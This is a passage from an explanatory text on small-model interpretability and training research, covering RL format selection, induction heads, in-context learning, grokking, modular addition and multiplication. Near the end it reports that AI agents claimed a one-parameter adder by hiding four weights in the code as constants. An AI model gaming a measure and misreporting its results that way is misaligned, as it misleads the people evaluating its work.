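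Outsiders rarely know what was in a published model's pretraining text, so they can't easily tell what reinforcement learning added. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. They used mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 have solutions in code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has them in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K and tracked which format the models used.

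A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections soon wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy improved most during the same period. By the end, pass@1 was much higher, but pass@64 had fallen below its peak, probably because the answers had become less varied. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats, kept pass@64 stable and led to a similar pass@1.

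The format that came to dominate during reinforcement learning was usually the one with the highest accuracy beforehand, even if it wasn't the most common. In one run, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it switched to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. Its overall accuracy fell. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model will settle on its best method.

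With all three collections, the billion-parameter model came to produce mostly solutions in ordinary language, which had been its least common format at first. Each model converged on a single format, but a researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have predicted the wrong format for the larger one.

These results support the view that reinforcement learning mainly selects from what pretraining has taught. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found cases where reinforcement learning seems to do more in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

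On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever problems the model practised on. On longer problems, practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Practice worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, because the model sometimes solved them and could earn a reward.

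Zhang and colleagues argue that this resolves the disagreement. Studies that found no new ability, including *Echo Chamber*, tested models on problems that pretraining had already covered well, while studies that found gains used less familiar problems. Zhao and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since all three of their collections were based at least partly on GSM8K's training problems.

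But pass@128 can rise without the model learning a new method. Suppose a model gets each step of an 18-step problem right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is about 1%. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds in 15% of attempts, and its pass@128 is nearly 100%. The model can now solve problems it almost always failed before, but only because it has become more reliable at steps it already knew. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

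Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, the models failed to apply their skills there. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

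Zhang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, here meaning further next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. With total computation held equal, spending most of it on mid-training and then a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better. They tested only one model size, and the best split may change with size, as the preferred format did in *Echo Chamber*.

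Finally, Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers. nanochat rewards any answer that ends in the right number, which can strengthen faulty reasoning that happens to work. In one of Silberstein's examples, the model solved a discount problem with slightly wrong reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues added the reward for steps, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4% to 5%, and the models made fewer errors in the structure of their solutions. This reward was easy to add because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step.

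## Finding the mechanism in networks of one or two layers

Researchers can use a network's parameters to work out much of how it arrives at its answers if it has only one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic did this with small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They left out the MLPs because they had made much less progress in understanding them. That is a large omission, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

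### Reading a one-layer network

Without attention, a network can do no better than a table of token pairs, with a high probability for "Obama" after "Barack", for example.

An attention head adds a contribution from each token so far. Leaving out positions and normalisation, the scores for the next token after the current token b are

z = U E[b] + Σₐ wₐ × U O V E[a]

Here a stands for each token so far, and wₐ is the attention weight the head gives it. A network with several heads has one such sum for each. The weights come from applying softmax to

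s(b, a) = (Q E[b]) · (K E[a]) / √d

These matrices are fixed after training, so a researcher can multiply them out for every token in the vocabulary to get two tables for each head. The attention table holds s(b, a), which determines how strongly the head attends from the current token b to an earlier token a. The output table holds U O V E[a], which determines how much attending to a raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these tables the QK and OV circuits.

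Together, the tables describe three-token patterns called *skip-trigrams*, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Any amount of text can separate the first two. In one of the models, "Israel" followed later by "K" raised the score of "nes", which continues the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Other skip-trigrams handle words that the tokenizer splits only in some positions. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. When the current token is "R", a head can attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

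A one-layer model without an MLP is therefore a table of token pairs plus a collection of skip-trigrams. Most skip-trigrams involve copying. In 10 of one model's 12 heads, attending to a token mainly raised that same token's score. Copying is a simple form of *in-context learning*, which means using examples or patterns in the prompt to do a task better, without any change to the parameters.

Each table would fit on a page for microgpt, whose 27 tokens give 729 entries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries. They compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, which is far from knowing everything in it. The entries also don't act independently, because attention weights add up to 1. If another token gets more attention, "Israel" has less effect.

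### An error that follows from the design

English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose one head handles both, by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The output table has one number for the effect of "keep" on "mind" and one for its effect on "bay". Let these be 2 and 3. With invented attention weights, the head adds the following to the scores:

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
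|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The output table doesn't depend on the current token, and attention weights are never negative, so a head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In this example, it even raises "bay" more than "mind" after "in". Different numbers could change that, but none would make the head raise "mind" more than "bay" after "in" and also "bay" more than "mind" after "at".

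This error follows from how the head multiplies its matrices, so a researcher can predict it before the model generates any text. Explanations of model errors usually start from an error that someone has noticed. Elhage and colleagues then found many such unwanted skip-trigrams in the weights of their models, though they chose the most interesting ones to publish.

They did not measure how often this made the models' predictions wrong, or how much it added to the loss. Other parts of a network can compensate. The table of token pairs can make "bay" less likely after "in", although this also affects sentences without "keep". A second head could attend to "keep" only from "at". In an ordinary transformer, the MLP can respond to the combination of "keep" and "in".

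### Induction heads

A head in the first layer can't search for the token that came after the last "seven". Its score for an earlier token depends on that token and its position, and not on the token before it. Two layers can do this search by dividing the work. Take the text "moss seven lamp brick seven", where the model has to predict what comes next:

| Token | Predecessor, added by the first layer | Same as the current token, "seven"? |
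|---|---|---|
| moss | – | No |
| seven | moss | No |
| lamp | seven | Yes |
| brick | lamp | No |
| seven (current) | brick | No |

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token. The second layer's keys include this information, so the key at "lamp" contains "seven". When the current token is "seven", an *induction head* in the second layer compares it with the keys, finds the match at "lamp", and raises the score of "lamp". If the model then adds "lamp" to the text, the same process raises the score of "brick", and the repetition continues. If there is no match, the induction head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

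Unlike a skip-trigram, which applies only to particular tokens, an induction head can work with any token. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads attended to the right places. They also multiplied out the matrices and confirmed that the heads match a token with copies of itself and then raise the probability of the token they attend to, as the explanation requires.

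The explanation is slightly too simple even for their own model. After publication, they found an error in the code behind one diagram. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

Adam Scherlis's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how complete the explanation is in similar two-layer models and reported the results in a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They replaced the heads' attention weights with idealised ones and checked how much of each head's reduction in loss remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, matching one token preserved about 65%, and matching two in a row added 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

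### How much in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, including in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and tracked this difference through the training of 34 models. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, at the same time as induction heads formed. At 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

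The match in timing could be a coincidence, so the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This change makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

They also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They consider the evidence from small models with MLPs only suggestive. They did no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

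For the large models, the evidence is mainly the timing and a few examples. One head in the largest model copied random sequences and also matched words with their translations in English, French and German. Another head matched lines that followed the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish" and less to "grey bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Induction heads can evidently do more than literal copying, but these examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

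The measure is also doubtful. After the jump, two-layer models and 13-billion-parameter models all scored about 0.4, although large models are much better at learning a task from examples in the prompt.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by removing most of the training signal for copying. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one, the loss excluded every token that completed a pair already seen in the passage, or 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model whose loss excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%.

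The researchers then used 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". At the end of training, the model with little practice in copying averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the prompt's examples never included the right answer, the model with little practice scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. This second comparison puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage, because copying an answer from the prompt is always wrong. Still, a model can learn to pick up such tasks from examples without becoming good at copying.

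The altered model still formed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't prove them unnecessary. But it undermines the argument from timing. When Şahin and colleagues calculated Olsson's measure only for tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model, so the jump mostly reflects copying. They also cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that another kind of head matters more for learning tasks from examples. Some of those heads may begin as induction heads and change later in training.

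### What in the training text produces it

Small models learn simpler statistics first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small transformers trained on random sequences, each generated with its own probabilities for which token follows which. The models began with uniform guesses, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and then switched abruptly to predicting from how often each token had followed the current one. The simpler method delayed the models' learning of this more accurate one.

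For ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads start to form:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each training step, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should appear after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 passages of the same length, they should appear after about 410 million tokens but fewer than 800 steps. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so a small model is a good guide to when they appear in a larger one.

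Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models on artificial text, controlling how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common repeats were.

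Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appeared after fewer steps with longer passages of ordinary text, which contain more repeated pairs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they appeared after more steps with longer passages in a synthetic task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that a longer passage also makes the right token harder to find. In a synthetic task, this disadvantage can outweigh the extra repetition.

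Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used handwritten characters instead of text to study how training data affects in-context learning. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by an image to classify. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or find it in the sequence. To test in-context learning, the researchers used two new characters and labelled them 0 and 1 at random.

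In-context learning was stronger when characters appeared in clusters, which the researchers call *burstiness*. It also strengthened as they increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. The model has few chances to memorise a rare character's label, but when the character appears in clusters, the label is often nearby. Names in a novel are similarly rare and clustered. Giving characters several possible labels, or using more varied drawings of them, also made memorising harder and strengthened in-context learning.

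In most of these experiments, models either memorised or learned from context. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in a natural language, though they memorised only the common characters. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from context when trained on the same data.

Clusters alone can also teach a model to repeat any label it has seen. To guard against this, Chan and colleagues included a second character as often as the right one. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that in language tasks, too, such contrast within a context makes the difference between in-context learning and indiscriminate copying.

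### Why it can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million and found that in-context learning rose and then disappeared. The loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal this change. The models came to rely on memorised labels even though the answer was always available in the sequence.

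Making the network deeper did not prevent the loss of in-context learning. Having more characters slowed the loss, and penalizing large parameters seemed to stop it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer network without MLPs, where they could look for the mechanism. They tested the network on sequences with two characters whose usual labels they had swapped. At the peak of in-context learning, it mostly gave the swapped labels, but later it gave the labels from training. When the right label was missing from the sequence, it did little better than chance, which showed that it had learned to choose the memorised label from among those present.

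The change took place in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second layer hardly changed. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, the network behaved as it had at those points. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone because it shows which layer's changes were responsible.

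Singh and colleagues suspected that memorising replaced in-context learning because it is easier to connect a drawing with a fixed label than with a different drawing of the same character. When they made the drawing in the sequence identical to the one in the question, in-context learning persisted, and it did not decline in a 12-layer network either.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general explanation. When the number of training tasks is finite, the model is always moving towards memorising them, but an incomplete version of that solution is close to the general rule. In-context learning therefore appears partway through training and fades as the model fits its training data more closely.

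Under both explanations, a model may lose in-context learning if it sees the same fixed associations many times. Ordinary text has many more rare names and new combinations, so the finding doesn't imply that large language models will lose the ability with more training.

### A first exercise, and how to check it

A good first exercise is a task that needs only a small network and has an answer the student already knows. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a tutorial written for an AI safety course, uses sequences of eight digits from 0 to 3. The model has to reverse the sequence and add one to each digit, with 3 becoming 0 (addition modulo 4). For 0 1 2 3 2 0 3 1, the correct output is 2 0 1 3 0 3 2 1.

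The tutorial's network is trained on 60,000 of the 65,536 possible sequences and gets every digit right when tested on the rest. It has one layer, with one attention head and an MLP, and represents each token with only four numbers.

The tutorial's explanation is that the head finds the digit in the mirrored position and the MLP adds one. It prints the attention weights for one sequence:

| Output digit | Mirrored input digit | Attention to it |
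|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8th | 95% |
| 2nd | 7th | 94% |
| 3rd | 6th | 63% |
| 4th | 5th | 90% |
| 5th | 4th | 0.2% |
| 6th | 3rd | 7% |
| 7th | 2nd | 90% |
| 8th | 1st | 90% |

Most rows fit the explanation, but the fifth and sixth do not. For the fifth output digit, the head gives almost no attention to the eight input digits, yet the network gets the answer right. Perhaps the head attends to a digit only when that digit has certain values, so that a lack of attention also carries information. Grouping the attention weights from many sequences by the value of the mirrored digit would test this.

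The second half of the explanation is also doubtful. Adding one to a single digit needs only a list with four entries (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0), which a head's output table can store. A network without an MLP could therefore solve the task if it had enough numbers per token. In the predictions the tutorial prints from before the MLP, the most likely digit is already right for two of the four output digits shown.

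To check the explanation by ablation, the tutorial sets each part's output to zero:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| MLP removed | 17.67% |
| Attention removed | 29.19% |

Guessing among four digits would give 25% accuracy. The tutorial says that removing attention did more damage, but the figures show that removing the MLP did. They confirm that this network depends on both attention and the MLP, but they don't show what either does. Accuracy below 25% suggests that the rest of the network, which was trained together with the MLP, favours wrong digits without it. Finding out whether the task needs an MLP would require training a new network without one.

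Other interventions test the explanation more directly. A student could force the head to give all its attention to the mirrored digit, as Redwood did with idealised weights, and see whether accuracy stays at 100%. Forcing it to attend to a different digit should change the output to that digit plus one. To remove a part, it often helps to replace its output with its average rather than zero, because the rest of the network then receives values closer to those it received in training.

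Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change very little, so removing both together is also worth trying. The choice of measure can mislead too. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, removing most heads other than the induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. The damaged models were worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the induction heads to get right from context.

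## Training on tasks whose rule is known

Like the digit-reversing exercise, arithmetic and board games have known rules, but they are harder. A program can generate as many correct examples as training needs, and researchers who know the rule can work out which intermediate results to look for in the network. They can see whether the network learned the rule, learned a different method that gives the same answers, or stopped improving before it solved the task.

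### Grokking

The best-studied task of this kind is *modular addition*, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained the model on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

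The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called *grokking*. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues saw it with all five random seeds they compared.

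Grokking depended on *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Without weight decay or a similar setting, the networks never generalised. Grokking also depended on limiting the number of training examples. When the training set included enough of the sums, the losses on training and test sums fell together.

### Adding with sines and cosines

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. Its embeddings place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so it can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

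The network represents the angle of a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which sets how far around the circle each number is from the one before. The attention layer and the MLP then combine the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices use these results to give each possible answer c a score:

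cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others, but with a single frequency the margin is tiny. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the answer off by 8 scores only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

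The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing 433 of the 512 numbers computed by the MLP with values from the formulas the explanation predicts raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70%. Blocking the sines and cosines between the MLP and the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

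### What changed before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the method had developed at each point in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those frequencies are kept, so it shows how well the trigonometric method works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

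| Passes through the training set | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was building the trigonometric method while its test results hardly changed. Memorisation and the trigonometric method both gave the right answers on the training sums, but the trigonometric method needed smaller parameters, so weight decay favoured it. The test results improved sharply when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

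Restricted loss can explain a jump afterwards, but it could not have predicted this one, because the researchers had to use the finished network to identify which frequencies to keep. The frequencies depend partly on the random starting parameters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in networks without attention, each MLP unit ends up with a single frequency. It also proves, for a simplified version, that the frequencies compete within each unit, and that one with a head start in size and alignment grows exponentially faster than the rest.

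### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's method Clock and described another, Pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15° past 12. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the sum. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line.

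Pizza has a weakness that Clock doesn't have. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In formulas, Pizza multiplies Clock's score by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

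Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which learned attention weights make possible, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute. Zhong and colleagues built networks that mixed learned attention weights with fixed equal ones in different proportions. Networks with more learned attention tended towards Clock, and those with less, or with greater width, tended towards Pizza. However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left working out the others' methods for later.

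Researchers now disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed and learned attention use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a common algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. Clock and Pizza both place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies, but they should have different weak spots, which a researcher can test for.

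*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran such a test on networks that had learned addition with 31 numbers under various training rules. It used a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is low if a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers. Their example of Clock scored 0.85 and their example of Pizza scored 0.17. Every network in the new test scored at least 0.976, so all of them looked like Clock. The paper also shows that a good fit isn't enough to identify a method, because Clock's formulas accounted for 81% of the variation in scores that the researchers had generated from Pizza's formulas.

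### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Grokking is relevant to a dispute about large models. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that as models got larger, their scores on some tests stayed near chance and then jumped, although their loss fell smoothly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps often come from the way the tests are scored. Suppose a test counts an 11-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, steady progress on digits looks like this:

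| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 90% |

This partly explains the results of *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), which trained a transformer with only 57 parameters to add ten-digit numbers. In a typical run of such a model, the share of correct tokens climbs to between 50% and 70% while almost no complete sums are right, which roughly matches the table. The share of complete sums that are right then rises from 0% to over 90% within a few thousand steps, so accuracy on single digits must also have risen quickly, to about 99%.

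The scoring method doesn't explain the jump in Nanda's network either, because the test loss, which has no threshold for success, also dropped suddenly. Only the restricted loss, which isolates one mechanism, had been falling gradually beforehand.

In large models, too, all-or-nothing scoring seems to explain some jumps but not others. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance on certain tests until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

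Recent work on small networks suggests that the underlying change can start very early. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong answers in the training set that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves in the parameters and used them to build cleaned-up networks, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. But the researchers supplied the clean waves, so the result shows that the original networks had learned an important part of the algorithm, though it doesn't establish that they had a working version.

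Small networks show that a gradual internal change can produce a sudden improvement, even on a fair measure. This doesn't settle what happens as models get larger. Grokking takes place within one network over thousands of passes through the same examples, while the dispute is about models of different sizes, which see most of their text only a few times.

### Why multiplication gets stuck

A network can also neither memorise its examples nor find the rule. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, using products of two four-digit numbers. Each digit was a separate token, so the failure could not be caused by how a tokenizer splits numbers.

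Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. If a and b are the two numbers and c is their product, each digit of c comes from a running total t:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = last digit of tₖ

rₖ = tₖ / 10, rounded down

Here r is the carry, which starts at zero. For 12 × 34, a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3:

| k | Products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
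|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits are much harder. For example, c₃ depends directly on four products and on six more through the carry.

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 multiplication problems. Ordinary training used only the problem and the answer. Another method, *implicit chain-of-thought*, also included the worked steps at first. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 + 360 and the sum so far, 408. The researchers then removed eight tokens of the working at each stage, until the network had to give the answer directly.

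| Training | Network | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 layers, 4 heads | Under 1% |
| Ordinary | 12 layers, 8 heads | Under 1% |
| Worked steps, gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
| Running totals as extra targets | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

The network with ordinary training got only about 1% of its training problems right, so it hadn't even memorised them. It quickly learned c₀ and c₁, the two rightmost digits, and c₇, the leftmost. It learned c₂ later, but never learned c₃ to c₆. About 81% of its digits were right, so scoring by digit would make it look fairly competent. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over the eight digits, it would have got about 19% of whole products right instead of about 1%. The useful measure here is the loss for each digit, which shows where training stopped making progress.

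The successful network uses attention to store products for later. In the first layer, a head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs that digit depends on. For c₂, one of these positions is b₂, where two first-layer heads have stored the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂).

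Bai and colleagues checked for the running total by fitting a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a value from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the total much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. Changing a digit in the problem also affected the answer digits that depend on it in the successful network, while the failed one missed many of these dependencies. The researchers call their explanation partial, and the evidence is weaker than for modular addition, where replacing parts of the network with formulas left the answers intact.

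The explanation did suggest a repair. Bai and colleagues trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running total at each digit, and added the error to the usual loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted total − true total)²

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. For 12 × 34, the extra targets would be 8, 10 and 4. Adding such targets raised accuracy to 99% without any worked steps. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply, but ordinary training didn't find how. The method requires knowing the running totals in advance, so it would not help with a task whose rule is unknown.

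The order in which networks learn also differs from the way people are taught. With the extra targets, the network learned the outer digits first and c₅ last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports another example, in which transformers compare two four-digit numbers. People start with the first digits and move on only if they are equal, but the transformers improved on close pairs, such as 6183 and 6189, and easy ones, such as 7291 and 4813, at the same time.

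### Writing the problem as a grid

Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers have trouble learning to combine information from distant positions. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that the distance comes from writing the problem on one line. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

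Wei multiplies two binary numbers using a grid, with the product of one digit from each number, aᵢ × bⱼ, in each cell. The contents then move diagonally, one cell at a time, into a column that adds them up and passes carries to the next row. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells contain 1. Adding along the diagonals gives 1, 2 and 1, and carrying turns this into 1001, which is 9.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule. The network is a *cellular automaton*, which updates every cell from its immediate neighbours and repeats the same update until nothing changes. Wei trained it on numbers of up to six binary digits, and it then multiplied every tested pair correctly, including pairs of numbers with 4,096 binary digits each.

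The result is impressive, but the network had much more help than Bai's. The grid already contains every product of two digits, so the network only has to add and carry. Wei also trained it on the correct next state of the grid, so it learned single steps of a known procedure instead of inferring the whole procedure from answers. The network can also take more steps for longer numbers, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers.

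The grid alone was not enough either. Transformers trained on the same grids predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei argues that the layout and the type of network have to suit each other. The experiments support that, and they don't contradict Bai and colleagues' finding about transformers that read a problem as a line of tokens, which is how language models receive it. Bai and colleagues' claim that larger networks don't help is more doubtful, because they tested no network with more than 12 layers and cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95%.

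### Weights set by hand

A network can represent a rule if someone can choose weights that carry it out, whether or not training would find those weights. *Tracr*, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, automatically translates short programs into transformer weights. Its purpose is to give researchers networks whose workings are fully known, on which they can test methods for analysing trained networks.

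Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, with weights either trained or set by hand. It began when two AI coding agents, given the same prompt, trained models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. The smallest trained model on the contest's list now has 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand has 10. Zarechnev and Claude's trained model has 57.

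Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that a system of AI agents reduced an adder to five parameters. The agents had also claimed a one-parameter version, but they had moved the other four weights into the program code as constants. This exposes a weakness in the contest's measure, which counts a parameter used in several places only once and excludes fixed position codes, so much of the knowledge of how to add can be in the design instead of the parameters.

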